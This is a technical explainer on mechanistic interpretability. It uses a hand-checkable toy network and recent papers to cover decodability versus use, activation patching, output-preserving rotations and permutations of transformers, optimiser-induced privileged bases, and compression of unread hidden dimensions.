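# How to tell which internal representations a neural network uses

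## Representations, codes and what it means for a network to use one

A neural network is a program that turns an input into an output through a long series of simple numerical steps, whose settings it learns from examples during training. Between input and output it computes many intermediate numbers, and some of these carry information about something recognisable, such as the position of an edge in a photograph or the city where a landmark stands. Researchers call such numbers internal representations. The field of mechanistic interpretability tries to work out what the intermediate numbers do. This is difficult because the numbers can carry information that the network never uses, and because two networks can give the same output for every input while computing very different intermediate numbers.

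### Layers, weights and activations

A neural network computes in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, computes weighted sums of them, and usually passes each sum through a simple nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The resulting list is the next layer's input. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every input, while the lists change with the input. The list that a layer computes for a given input is its activation, or hidden state, and each entry is a unit, or neuron. We can picture the list as a point in a space with one dimension per entry. A direction in that space is then a weighted mix of units.

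Current language models are transformers, which have some additional structure. A transformer first splits text into tokens, which are often smaller than words. For example, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an openly available language model, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). Each token becomes a list of numbers, which a stack of blocks then refines. Each block contains an attention layer, which lets each position in the text use information from itself and earlier positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small layered network that processes each position separately.

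Each layer in a transformer adds its output to the list it receives. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running total the residual stream. At any depth, it is the sum of the token's initial list and everything that earlier layers have written. A layer reads from the stream by multiplying it by a matrix of weights, so it does not read any direction that the matrix sends to zero. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones, while a single attention head (one of several units working in parallel inside an attention layer) often handles only 64 or 128. Layers can therefore write to different parts of the stream without interfering with each other. What a layer writes stays there until another layer removes it, whether or not any later layer reads it.

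### A network small enough to check by hand

It is hard to keep all this straight in a model with billions of weights, and theorists often build a toy instead. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, chose the weights of a small network by hand so that it would solve a puzzle about matching pairs of shapes, and used it to explain their theory. The following network is smaller still. It has two inputs, a and b, each of which is either −1 or +1. Its hidden state has four units:

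h = (h1, h2, h3, h4) = (a, a, b, 0)

and its output is a weighted sum of them:

y = 2h1 + 0h2 + h3 + 4h4 = 2a + b.

These are all the inputs it can receive:

| a | b | hidden state | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | (−1, −1, −1, 0) | −3 |
| −1 | +1 | (−1, −1, +1, 0) | −1 |
| +1 | −1 | (+1, +1, −1, 0) | +1 |
| +1 | +1 | (+1, +1, +1, 0) | +3 |

The network stores a in both h1 and h2, but its output uses only h1, because h2 has an output weight of zero. h4 has the largest output weight, 4, but is zero on every input.

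A network's code for a variable is the set of units or directions that carry the variable in its activations, together with the values they take. Here the code for b is one unit whose value is b. If the hidden state were instead (a + b, a − b), with output weights of 1.5 and 0.5, the output would still be 2a + b, but no single unit would carry a or b. A change to the weights that alters the hidden states but not the outputs is called a symmetry of the network, and large networks have many.

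### Decodable, important, used

Saying that the network represents *a* in its hidden layer can mean three things. It can mean that *a* is decodable, so an outside reader could recover it from the activations. It can mean that some part of the hidden layer matters for behaviour, so interfering with that part changes the output. Or it can mean that the network uses *a* there, so later computation reads *a* from that part along the network's own routes, and changing *a* there changes what follows.

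All three hold for h1, but only decodability holds for h2. The toy network also shows that a part can have both decodability and importance without being used. Treat h2 and h3 as one part. An outside reader can recover a from the pair by looking at h2, and setting the pair to zero changes the output because it removes h3. Yet nothing in the network reads a from the pair. Mistaking this combination for use is much harder to notice in a real network, where a "part" may be a whole layer with thousands of units.

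Su and Zhang (2026), in *Encoding, Decodability, and Use*, give formal versions of these ideas, as part of an audit of a benchmark for guessing a drone's intent from video. Write φ for a representation, M for a variable and f for the whole classifier. The representation encodes M if the mutual information I(φ; M), the amount by which knowing φ reduces uncertainty about M, exceeds some positive threshold. A family of readers decodes M if it contains a reader R whose expected error in predicting M from φ falls below a tolerance ε. The classifier uses M if

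P(f | do(M = m₁)) ≠ P(f | do(M = m₂))

for some pair of values m₁ and m₂. The "do" means that an experimenter sets M to the value, as opposed to waiting for cases in which M happens to have it.

Even in very simple cases, encoding does not imply decodability, and decodability does not imply use. Let M be drawn from a standard normal distribution and let φ = M². The representation gives the size of M exactly but loses its sign. Under squared error, the best guess of M from φ is therefore always zero, so no decoder does better with φ than without it. To show that a decodable variable can go unused, Su and Zhang take φ = (M, Z), with Z independent of M, and a classifier that outputs only the sign of Z. A decoder can recover M perfectly by copying the first entry, but setting M to any other value does not change the classifier's output.

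Their definition of use suits an audit of a whole classifier, but it applies to f as a whole, not to any place inside it. By this definition the toy network uses a, since setting a to +1 instead of −1 raises y by 4. That is correct, but the definition doesn't determine whether the output gets a from h1 or from h2, which a claim about internal representations must specify.

Observation alone cannot settle which of h1 and h2 the network uses here, because the two units are equal on every input. Any statistic computed on one has the same value for the other. Both predict a without error, and both have a correlation of about 0.89 with y if the four inputs are equally common. Neuroscientists know this problem well. In *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, Pohl, Walker and colleagues give a toy example in which a person looks at an apple and decides whether to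 eat it. One brain area represents the apple's ripeness and drives the decision, and its activity spills over into a neighbouring area that plays no part in the decision. The neighbouring area still carries information about both the ripeness and the decision. Pohl and colleagues conclude that "Use implies causality". The evidence they value most comes from directly manipulating neurons while keeping the stimulus the same. In one classic experiment, stimulating cells that prefer a certain direction of motion biased reports of the perceived motion towards that direction.

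### Two notions of actual use

*Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four properties that people conflate when they talk about representations. An internal state may carry information. That information may be useful, meaning it bears on the system's goals. It may be in a usable format, meaning later stages could process it. And the system may actually use it, which is a matter of causal effect. For example, a rat in a maze may encode the texture of the walls in a usable format even though this information doesn't help it find the food. Signals in the retina contain useful information about the identity of the object in view, but extracting it takes a good deal of further processing.

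On this basis Baker and colleagues sort research into three levels. At Level 1, anything that carries information counts as a representation. Level 2 requires useful information, a usable format or both, and the standard test is whether a simple linear decoder can recover the variable. Level 3 requires that the system actually use the information. Baker and colleagues insist that the levels are not a ranking, and for some purposes they are plainly right. An engineer adapting a trained network to a new task needs the right information in a convenient format, whether or not the original network used it. Level 3 can even be too strict. Someone who has memorised a foreign phrase by sound alone has stored a pattern that has almost no effect on their behaviour, but it may come to have one as they learn the language. Still, the levels matter when a claim is made at one level and the evidence is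 from another. In an informal poll at a 2024 neuroscience conference, Baker and colleagues asked visitors to their poster at which level they think about representations and at which they publish. Some said they thought at Level 3 and published at Level 2, and nobody reported the reverse.

Actual use can be defined in two ways. Under the first definition, a system uses an internal state if the state causally influences outward behaviour. This is easier to measure and requires few assumptions about how the system works inside. Under the second, the state only has to influence some downstream subsystem. Baker and colleagues give the example of neurons that hold an item in working memory when the item turns out not to be needed. The memory system has used these neurons, although there is no visible effect on behaviour.

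In the toy network the two versions agree, because only the output is downstream of h. They disagree if we add a unit k = h2 with an output weight of zero. The new unit reads a from h2, but an experimenter who measures only y cannot detect this. The broader version, which counts any influence on later computation, therefore better fits the question of which representations a network uses, even though most experiments measure the final output. But it refers to subsystems, so applying it requires knowing or assuming how the system divides into parts. This is easier for an artificial network than for a brain, because every connection can be inspected, though deciding which groups of connections count as a unit still takes judgement.

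For Baker and colleagues, the user of a representation is the process that takes it as input and performs the task in question. There doesn't need to be an observer inside the network who looks at the representation. In the toy network, the user is a weighted sum.

### Patching and the total effect

The basic tool for testing use is patching. A researcher runs the network on one input, the base, but replaces part of its activations with the values that part takes on another input, the source. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the procedure for a language model. The researcher chooses two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in", and saves the model's activations on the Louvre prompt. They then run the model on the Colosseum prompt, overwrite the chosen activations with the saved ones, and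 measure how far the model's scores for "Rome" and "Paris" move. They repeat this for every part of interest. Lincroft and colleagues show that a single replacement can be enough to change the answer. They take the state at the word "Tower" in layer 20 from a prompt about the Eiffel Tower and put it into the model's run on a prompt about the Colosseum, and the model's answer changes from "Rome" to "Paris".

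In symbols, let x be the base input and x′ the source input. Let h(x) be the hidden state and g the rest of the network, so that y(x) = g(h(x)). Choose a set S of units and let R be the remaining ones. The effect of patching S is

g(h_S(x′), h_R(x)) − g(h(x)),

that is, the output with S from the source and everything else from the base, minus the ordinary output on the base. The total effect is the change in the output when the source replaces the whole base input:

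TE = y(x′) − y(x).

Geiger and colleagues give this definition for the case where the variable being changed is the entire input. Papers use these terms loosely, so it is worth checking what each one means by them. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025), for example, uses "total effect" for the effect of patching one component. "Activation patching" also refers to several operations, including overwriting activations with zeros, and Geiger and colleagues prefer "interchange intervention" for the swap between two inputs.

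For the base (a, b) = (−1, +1), the toy network has y = −1. The table shows the output after each patch for two sources.

| Part patched | Source (+1, +1) | Source (+1, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| h1 | +3 | +3 |
| h2 | −1 | −1 |
| h3 | −1 | −3 |
| h4 | −1 | −1 |
| all four | +3 | +1 |
| *Total effect* | *4* | *2* |

Patching h1 changes y by 2(a′ − a), which is the entire total effect when only a differs between the inputs. Patching h2 changes y by 0 · (a′ − a) = 0, although h2 receives the same new value as h1. Both units carry a, but the network uses only h1's copy to compute y, which no amount of recording would have revealed.

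h2 is an example of a more general case. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes directions along which activations differ between inputs but which lie in the null space of everything downstream, meaning that every later weight matrix sends them to zero. For instance, the activations inside an MLP layer affect the output only through one matrix. If that matrix sends a direction to zero, patching along that direction doesn't change the layer's output.

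In the column for the source (+1, −1), patching h1 gives +3, while the outputs for the two original prompts are −1 and +1. Heimersheim and Nanda observe that a patched output typically lies between the two original outputs. This one overshoots because the change in a raises y by 4, the change in b lowers it by 2, and the patch transfers only the change in a. An effect larger than the total effect is therefore not a sign of a faulty experiment.

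The choice of source also determines what the experiment tests. Ablation, which replaces a part with zero or with an average value, disturbs everything the part carries at once. The Colosseum prompt is in English, concerns a certain landmark and states a location. Patching can vary one of these facts while holding the others steady, for example by using an Italian version of the sentence as the source to find where the model represents the language. Patching also helps when h2 and h3 are treated as one part. Zeroing the pair changes y, but patching it from a source that differs only in a does not, so the pair no longer appears to play a role in handling a. However, patching does not show how the model handles whatever the two inputs have in common. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of swapping "Angela Merkel is the leader of" for "Joe Biden is the leader of", which reveals the components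 that distinguish the two politicians but none of those that make the answer a country in either case.

In the toy network, h4 is an extreme example. Its value is zero for both inputs, so patching it replaces zero with zero and never has an effect. But setting h4 to 1 by hand raises y by 4, twice as much as the same change to h1 does. This makes h4 a dormant pathway, a connection that could affect the output but carries no variation on normal inputs.

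### Causal relevance and causal role

Showing that a patch changes the output does not establish what the patched part was doing. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) distinguish causal relevance, which an intervention establishes when it changes the behaviour, from causal role, the operation that the part performs. Researchers had already learned not to infer that a network uses information just because it can be decoded, and Hu and colleagues think there is a similar gap between causal relevance and causal role. Such a gap can last for decades, as it has in research on the frog's prey-catching reflex, which Baker and colleagues discuss. Biologists have long known that a region of the frog's brain responds to small dark moving spots and triggers the strike, but they still disagree about whether its activity stands for food or merely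 for small moving things.

The gap shows up even in the toy network. Moving h1 from the source (+1, +1) into the base (−1, +1) raises y by 4, so h1 is causally relevant. This result is consistent with h1 carrying a, but also with h1 carrying the product ab, since both go from −1 to +1 between these two inputs. The source (+1, −1) separates the hypotheses. Its product is −1, the same as in the base, so y would stay at −1 if h1 carried ab. Instead y rises to +3 again, as it would if h1 carried a. One can look up the answer in a network of four units, but in a large one the only way forward is to follow Hu and colleagues' recommendation to state the operation one believes the part performs and work out in advance which later quantities should change under an intervention and which should not.

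The rest of the system also responds to the damage, which makes the results harder to interpret. If experimenters briefly silence a certain region in a zebra finch's brain, the bird's song breaks down at once. If they destroy the region permanently, the song gets worse for a while and then recovers. Hu and colleagues read this as evidence that the sudden silencing disrupted downstream circuits, so its effect was a poor measure of what the region itself contributes. A similar effect occurs in language models within a single run. After researchers ablate an attention head, later components partly compensate for the loss, by an amount that varies from input to input. The measured effect then combines the head's own contribution with the response of the later components.

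Combining interventions can reveal more than using one alone. Hu and colleagues cite an experiment on mice that had to remember a planned movement during a short delay. When the experimenters silenced the relevant area in one hemisphere, its activity was disturbed but returned to its normal course soon after the silencing ended. When they silenced both hemispheres, the activity did not recover before the delay was over. Neither result means much alone, but together they suggest that each hemisphere can maintain the plan and restore it in the other.

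These tests are needed because the outputs don't determine what a network uses, even together with a full record of the activations. For example, changing the toy network's output weights from (2, 0, 1, 4) to (1, 1, 1, 4) leaves its hidden states the same on all four inputs, and it still computes 2a + b. But the network now uses both copies of a, so patching h2 from −1 to +1 raises y by 2. This raises the questions of how far a network's behaviour determines its code, and which tests can find the code it uses.

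## Rotations, permutations and rescalings that leave the output unchanged

The outputs of a network do not determine its code, because one layer's weights can cancel a change in the layer before. Take two layers with no nonlinear function between them. The first computes h = W₁x and the second computes y = W₂h. Choose any invertible matrix Q, meaning any linear change that another matrix, Q⁻¹, can undo. Then replace W₁ by QW₁ and W₂ by W₂Q⁻¹. The new hidden state is

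h′ = QW₁x = Qh,

and the new output is

y′ = (W₂Q⁻¹)(QW₁x) = W₂W₁x = y.

Some rotations, permutations and rescalings can make a network's hidden state look completely different without changing the output for any input. Han (2026), in *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes*, compares this to a compiler renaming a program's temporary variables, which changes the program's intermediate form but not what it computes.

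### The worked network in new coordinates

The network from the previous section has the hidden state (a, a, b, 0) and the output weights (2, 0, 1, 4). Rotate its first two units by 45 degrees and leave the others alone:

h1′ = (h1 + h2)/√2, h2′ = (h2 − h1)/√2.

Since h1 and h2 both equal a, these two units now hold (√2a, 0). Their output weights change from (2, 0) to (√2, −√2), and the output is √2 · √2a − √2 · 0 + b = 2a + b, as before.

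The two networks seem different when described unit by unit. The original has two copies of a, one of which does not affect the output. The rotated network has a single copy and a unit that is zero on every input. That unit has a sizeable output weight, so it looks like a second dormant pathway.

The same thing happens to interventions. Patching h1 on the base input (−1, +1) raised y to +3. It puts the first two units at (+1, −1), a combination that no input produces. In the rotated network, the same intervention puts these units at (0, −√2). The output is again +3, but the whole contribution of a comes through the unit that is normally zero. Patching the first unit of the rotated network instead amounts to patching h1 and h2 together in the original.

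If Q is a rotation or a reflection (an orthogonal matrix), it preserves lengths and angles, and its inverse is its transpose, Qᵀ. Other choices of Q stretch the space, and then a direction that carries a variable changes differently from the weights that read it. A direction v becomes Qv, while a reader w, such as a row of weights or a probe, becomes wQ⁻¹ (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026, *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*). Suppose we multiply h1 by 10 and divide its output weight by 10. Raising a by 1 used to move the first two units by (1, 1), and now moves them by (10, 1). The weights that read them go from (2, 0) to (0.2, 0). The cosine between the two, a common measure of how well directions line up, rises from 0.71 to 0.995, but their product, which is what affects the output, stays at 2. The cosine therefore depends on a choice of units that has no effect on the output.

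### What survives a nonlinear function

The nonlinear functions between layers remove much of this freedom. ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, acts on each unit separately. If two units receive (1, −1), ReLU outputs (1, 0). If we first apply the 45-degree rotation, they receive (0, −√2), and ReLU outputs (0, 0). No later matrix can recover the 1, because every matrix maps (0, 0) to a vector of zeros.

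Two kinds of change to a ReLU network's hidden units leave its output unchanged. We can reorder the units, as long as their incoming and outgoing weights move with them. We can also multiply a unit's incoming weights and bias by any positive number λ and divide its outgoing weights by λ, because ReLU(λz) = λReLU(z). A negative λ doesn't work, since ReLU treats positive and negative numbers differently. *Geometry-induced Regularization in Deep ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) gives the rule for rescaling all hidden units at once: the weight from unit u to unit v is multiplied by λᵥ/λᵤ, with λ fixed at 1 for inputs and outputs.

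We can apply an invertible matrix A before the nonlinear function σ and compensate for it afterwards if σ(Az) = Bσ(z) for some invertible matrix B. Godfrey and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, call the set of such matrices A the intertwiner group of σ. For ReLU, this group contains only permutations combined with positive rescalings, according to the survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023).

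Separately trained networks differ by more than the order and scale of their units. Godfrey and colleagues fed the hidden state of one ReLU network into the later layers of another, through a connecting layer that could only reorder and rescale units. The combined network was much less accurate than one with an unrestricted linear connecting layer. So matching units one by one is not enough to translate between two such networks.

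### One rotation through a whole transformer

The hidden units of a transformer's MLP are subject to these limits. The residual stream is not, because every layer reads from it and writes to it through a matrix. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, proved that one can rotate the entire stream without changing the model's output. Write s for the stream at one position in the text and Q for a rotation. The proof follows the computation from start to finish:

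1. The embedding matrix, which supplies each token's initial list of numbers, takes on a factor of Q. The stream therefore starts as Qs instead of s.
2. Before a layer reads the stream, a step called RMSNorm divides the list by its root mean square, a measure of its overall size. Rotation does not change the size, so the result is Q times the old result.
3. Each matrix that reads the stream changes from W to WQᵀ. These are the query, key and value matrices in attention and the first matrix of the MLP. Because QᵀQ is the identity, they produce exactly the numbers they produced before, and everything inside the layer stays the same.
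4. Each matrix that writes to the stream changes from W to QW. A layer that used to add o now adds Qo, and the running total becomes Qs + Qo = Q(s + o).
5. At the end, the unembedding matrix, which turns the stream into a score for each possible next token, takes on a factor of Qᵀ and removes the rotation.

All layers have to share one rotation because of the addition in step 4. If a layer wrote its output in a different rotation, the sum would no longer be a rotated version of the old sum. Ashkboos and colleagues wanted a separate rotation for each block so that they could remove dimensions from the stream, and they had to insert an extra matrix into the residual connection to convert from one rotation to the next.

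This also works in practice. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, applied random rotations to a trained language model of about 200 million parameters. The loss, about 3.02, rose by far less than it varies between training runs with different random seeds. Gong, Zazo and colleagues (2026), in *ARO*, ran a similar test on a small untrained transformer. One shared rotation left the predictions essentially unchanged, but giving each matrix its own rotation altered them noticeably.

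### Gains and LayerNorm

In step 2, we assumed that RMSNorm only divides a vector by its size. In most models it also multiplies each coordinate by a learned number, its gain, and this multiplication does not commute with rotation. Suppose two coordinates have gains of 2 and 1 and hold the values (1, 0). Applying the gains and then the 45-degree rotation gives (√2, −√2). Rotating first gives (√2, −1/√2).

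The remedy is to fold the gains into the weights, which doesn't change the output. A matrix W that reads the normalised stream becomes W times a diagonal matrix of the gains, and the gains become 1. Older models often use LayerNorm, which also subtracts the average of the coordinates. This subtraction is linear, so Ashkboos and colleagues fold it into the matrices that write to the stream, including the embedding. The lists then have an average of zero when they reach LayerNorm, so it does the same as RMSNorm and the output is still unchanged.

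If the gains stay in the normalization layers, far fewer rotations leave the output unchanged. Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, shows that a rotation must then turn the diagonal matrix of gains at every RMSNorm layer into another diagonal matrix. When each pair of coordinates has different gains at one or more of these layers, only signed permutations can do this, meaning rotations that reorder the coordinates and flip the signs of some of them. LayerNorm permits only reordering and flipping all the signs together, because flipping just some of them changes the average of the coordinates.

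Real gains differ enough to tell coordinates apart. In five publicly available models, Sweeney found layers in which hundreds of coordinates had tied gains, but no two coordinates had tied gains in every layer. The signs matter too. Sweeney relabelled the coordinates of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, and then transferred to it an add-on trained on the original model for a sentiment task. Accuracy was 94.5% before the transfer and 94.4% after it with the correct signed permutation. With the correct order but no sign flips, accuracy was 52.3%, no better than without the add-on.

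Such a transformer can be rotated freely if folding is allowed, but otherwise only signed permutations leave its output unchanged. Sweeney's stricter answer, which permits only signed permutations, applies when someone copies a list of coordinate numbers from one stored model to another. Folding has to be allowed when the question is what can be learned from a model's behaviour, because the folded and unfolded models give the same outputs.

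### Freedom inside an attention head

The queries and keys in an attention head can also be transformed without changing the head's output. The head computes how much one position attends to another by multiplying a query vector q with a key vector k. If we multiply all queries by an invertible matrix Λ and all keys by the transpose of its inverse, every product qᵀk stays the same.

Many models restrict this freedom by using rotary position embeddings (RoPE), which rotate pairs of coordinates in the queries and keys by an angle that depends on the position in the text. Λ must then commute with these rotations, which leaves one rotation and one scale factor for each pair. For a head with D dimensions, *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (2026) counts D free parameters instead of D², or 128 instead of 16,384 when D = 128. Sharing keys between several query heads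 reduces the number further. RoPE does not act on a head's values, and *GaugeQuant* (2026) notes that we can still rotate these freely if the head's output matrix undoes the rotation.

This affects which measurements make sense. Rotating the residual stream preserves the angles between its vectors, but inside an attention head, Λ can change the angle between two queries without changing what the model does. Yao and colleagues show that this is still true, to a lesser degree, with RoPE.

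### Privileged bases

A basis is a set of axes for describing a space, and researchers call it privileged if something makes those axes special. ReLU privileges the individual units of an MLP because it acts on each one separately. Nothing comparable happens in the residual stream once the gains are folded in, so one would expect the stream's coordinates not to be special and each feature to be spread over many of them.

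In large trained transformers, a few coordinates of the residual stream take values up to 20 times larger than any other. Elhage and colleagues found the same pattern in their smaller model, where a typical layer had 20 to 60 outlier coordinates out of 1,280. They also used a more general test based on kurtosis, a measure of how common extreme values are. If features point in random directions, the entries of a single activation should look like draws from a bell curve, which has a kurtosis of 3. The measured kurtosis was far higher, but it fell to almost exactly 3 when they described the same activations in randomly rotated coordinates.

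They then looked for the cause of the outliers. Replacing LayerNorm with a version that treats all directions alike did not remove them. Rounding errors were also an unlikely cause, since rotating the trained model hardly affected it. They also trained a model with a fixed random rotation between the residual stream and the layers, so that the layers computed in one set of axes and communicated in another. This model learned as well as the ordinary one, and its outliers appeared along the axes in which the layers computed, but not along those of the stream. The main remaining candidate was Adam, the optimiser used in training.

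Plain gradient descent changes the weights in proportion to the gradient, the list of slopes of the loss with respect to each weight. Adam also divides each weight's step by a running estimate of the size of that weight's past gradients. Suppose the first gradient for two weights is (3, 4). Gradient descent moves along (3, 4). Adam divides 3 by 3 and 4 by 4, and moves along (1, 1). Now rotate the axes so that the same gradient becomes (5, 0). Adam moves along (1, 0), which is the direction (3, 4) in the old axes. Rotating the axes therefore changes the step Adam takes, but not the step gradient descent takes. Reordering the axes or flipping their signs makes no difference to Adam, because neither changes the size of any entry.

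Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, trained pairs of small transformers on addition modulo 47. The two models in each pair started out computing the same function, but Singh had rotated the queries and keys inside each head of one of them. Both then received the same data in the same order. With plain gradient descent, they remained equivalent to within rounding error. With Adam, they separated at the first step, and by the end of training the product of the query and key matrices differed between them by 56%. Rotation does not change this product, so Adam had reached different solutions rather than the same solution in different coordinates.

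The most direct evidence about the outliers comes from Caples and Neuhaus, in *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*. They trained the same 12-million-parameter language model on children's stories twice, once with Adam and once with gradient descent. Its excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 with Adam but stayed near zero with gradient descent, even though gradient descent took about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. The experiment covers only one small model, but it isolates the effect of the optimiser, which the earlier experiments did not. The axes can also help Adam train. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024) reports that Adam trains less well in randomly rotated coordinates, and that rotating across the whole network hurts training more than rotating within each layer.

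A large value on one coordinate can result from the training process. It is a real property of the stored network and may be a useful clue, but it doesn't show that the network's computation depends on that direction being a coordinate axis, since rotating the whole model removes the outlier without changing the model's behaviour.

### Do separately trained networks differ by a rotation?

Researchers made the rotated networks described so far on purpose. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, asked whether training alone produces them. The main experiment uses nine versions of Pythia-70m, a small language model with a 512-dimensional residual stream. All nine were trained on the same collection of text but started from different random weights.

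McCann's main tool was the sparse autoencoder, a second model that learns to reconstruct activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Its encoder selects the directions and their strengths, and its decoder adds them up. McCann trained one on the first network's activations and applied it to the other eight. The score was explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than always guessing the average activation. The mean score ranged from 0.75 to −2.11 across different places in the network and was negative everywhere from the third block onward.

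For each pair of networks at each place, McCann then fitted the rotation that brought one network's activations as close as possible to the other's on the same text (a Procrustes fit). After this rotation, the same autoencoder scored between 0.85 and 0.99 without retraining.

The fitted rotations also looked random. A standard measure of how far R is from doing nothing is ‖R − I‖, the square root of the sum of the squared differences between the entries of R and those of the identity matrix I. For a rotation in d dimensions,

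‖R − I‖² = 2d − 2 tr(R),

where tr(R) is the sum of the diagonal entries. For a random rotation this sum is close to zero, so the distance should be about √(2d), or 32.00 when d is 512. The average in the experiment was 31.99. The angles by which the rotations turn the space (the angles of their eigenvalues) also had the distribution one expects from random rotations. The closest permutation was 29.6 away, which is about as close as one can get to a random matrix by choosing the best permutation.

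The failed transfer and its repair are the strongest evidence here. They show that an autoencoder's dictionary is tied to the coordinates of the network it came from and can't be applied directly to another. The evidence that the rotations are random is weaker. For example, a matrix that shifts every coordinate along by one place and moves the last to the front is not random, but it would pass the first two tests, because its distance from the identity is exactly √(2d) and its angles are evenly spread around the circle. The comparison with permutations rules out this matrix, but other structured rotations could pass all three tests.

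It is also unclear whether the networks share the same features. In a smaller experiment on a toy transformer that tracks brackets, McCann gave an autoencoder pure noise with the same average and correlations as the real activations, and it reconstructed the noise with scores of 0.94 to 0.98. A high score after rotation may therefore mean only that the rotation lined up the broad statistics of the two networks. A better test is whether each dictionary direction becomes active on the same words in both networks. In Pythia, the average correlation rose from below 0.08 before the rotation to between 0.25 and 0.44 after it, a big improvement that still leaves much unexplained.

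McCann also trained a separate autoencoder on each network and compared their dictionaries directly. The best matches had an average cosine of 0.91 to 0.93, which is hard to reconcile with the other results. If the networks differed by a random rotation, a direction in one dictionary should be almost perpendicular to its counterpart in the other, and the best match among some 4,000 candidates should have a cosine below 0.2. McCann interprets the result to mean that the decoders agree and only the encoders are rotated, but rotating the activations should rotate both. One possible explanation is that the autoencoders started from the same random dictionary and many of their directions barely moved during training, in which case the high cosines are weak evidence about the networks.

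Two other studies are consistent with McCann's main result. In *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, Oskin (2026) trained models the size of GPT-2 small and aligned two of them using the directions that their unembeddings read. Their concept directions in the middle layers were still about 90 degrees apart, as unrelated directions would be. Sweeney used signed permutations to try to match the coordinates of models from separate training runs, such as Qwen2 and Qwen2.5. The matches failed on new data for the stream as a whole, and only 0.5% to 3.1% of coordinates had stable partners. Models fine-tuned from the same base kept nearly all their coordinates in place.

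McCann, an independent researcher, is the sole author, and the larger of the two models has only 71 million parameters. *Features of SAEs are universal*, McCann's summary of the work, asks readers to scrutinise the randomness claim in particular. It also says the account would be refuted if the fitted rotation did not improve the transfer for a pair of models with more than 10 billion parameters.

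### Moving the test with the network

If two networks give the same output for every input, no behavioural test can distinguish them. But a researcher can also inspect a trained network's weights, which determine which directions the later layers use. In the original worked network, the output does not depend on the direction (0, 1) in the first two units. In the rotated network, it does not depend on (1/√2, 1/√2), which is where the rotation sends (0, 1). The rotation changes the coordinates of the unused direction, but the later layers still do not use it.

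A causal test has to move in the same way. Let g be the part of the network after the hidden state. After the change of coordinates, the later part is g′(h′) = g(Q⁻¹h′). An intervention that adds δ to the old hidden state has to add Qδ to the new one, and then

g′(Qh + Qδ) = g(h + δ),

so the two interventions have the same effect. If the test swaps only the part of the activation that lies in some subspace, and the matrix P picks out that part, the new network needs QPQ⁻¹ instead of P.

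This also explains the puzzle at the end of the previous section, where changing the output weights from (2, 0, 1, 4) to (1, 1, 1, 4) left every hidden state and every output as it was. That change is itself a symmetry. On the first two units, take

Q(h1, h2) = (2h1 − h2, h2).

Since h1 and h2 both equal a on every input, Q sends (a, a) to (2a − a, a) = (a, a) and leaves every activation that one could record unchanged. It only affects states that no input produces, but it changes the weights from (2, 0) to (1, 1). Patching h2 from −1 to +1 adds (0, 2) to the activations, which changes y only in the new network. Patching the second unit is a different experiment in each network, because the old patch translates to adding Q(0, 2) = (−2, 2) in the new network, which still leaves y unchanged.

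Yao and colleagues conclude that a claim is not about a network's function if it changes when one rewrites the network without changing that function. That is right, but which representations a network uses is a question about that particular network, and its function need not settle the answer. For interpretability to be coordinate-free, we can reasonably require that the answer not depend on how one describes the activations. Some methods meet this condition more fully than others. Applying any matrix Q to the activations transforms the difference between their averages on two sets of inputs by the same Q, because averages and differences are linear. The direction of greatest variance transforms correctly under a rotation but not under a stretch, because stretching one axis enough can make that axis the direction of greatest variance.

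A description of a representation also has to include the weights that read it. Han trained a corrupted language model until its activations almost matched those of the intact model, scoring about 0.99 on a similarity measure that ignores rotation. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, was still 100 to 10,000 times worse. When Han trained it to match the intact model's outputs instead, its most likely next token matched the intact model's 98% of the time, although its activations were no better aligned than before.

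If we can choose any new coordinates for both the input and the output of a single matrix, we can turn it into a diagonal matrix of ones and zeros. The only property that doesn't depend on our choice is then its rank, the number of independent directions it passes on. More specific claims about the matrix need something that stays fixed, such as the tokens at either end of the model, the units on which a nonlinear function acts, or the other matrices that read the same stream.

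## Compression and hidden dimensions that later layers do not read

Rotating a hidden state changes its coordinates but keeps all of its dimensions. A hidden state can also lose dimensions without changing the output, either because they never vary on the data or because they vary but no later layer reads them. The worked network has a unit of each kind.

### Deleting h4 and h2

The hidden state is (a, a, b, 0) and the output weights are (2, 0, 1, 4). If we delete h4, the output is still 2a + b on all four inputs, because h4 contributes 4 · 0 on each. The network therefore doesn't need h4 on these inputs, but its output still depends on h4 through the weight of 4. If an unusual input activated this dormant pathway, the smaller network would leave out h4's contribution to the output.

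Deleting h2 leaves the output unchanged whatever value h2 takes, which shows that the output does not read h2. It doesn't rule out that the network uses a, because a reaches the output through h1. The conclusion also holds only if the other weights stay fixed. The version of the network with output weights (1, 1, 1, 4) does read h2, but if we delete h2 and raise the weight of h1 from 1 to 2, the output is still 2a + b on every input. A compression method can therefore remove a unit that the network uses without changing the output, if other units carry the same information and the method can adjust their weights.

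Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, give general tests for both kinds of direction. For unvarying directions, average the products of activations over n inputs:

G = (1/n) Σ h hᵀ.

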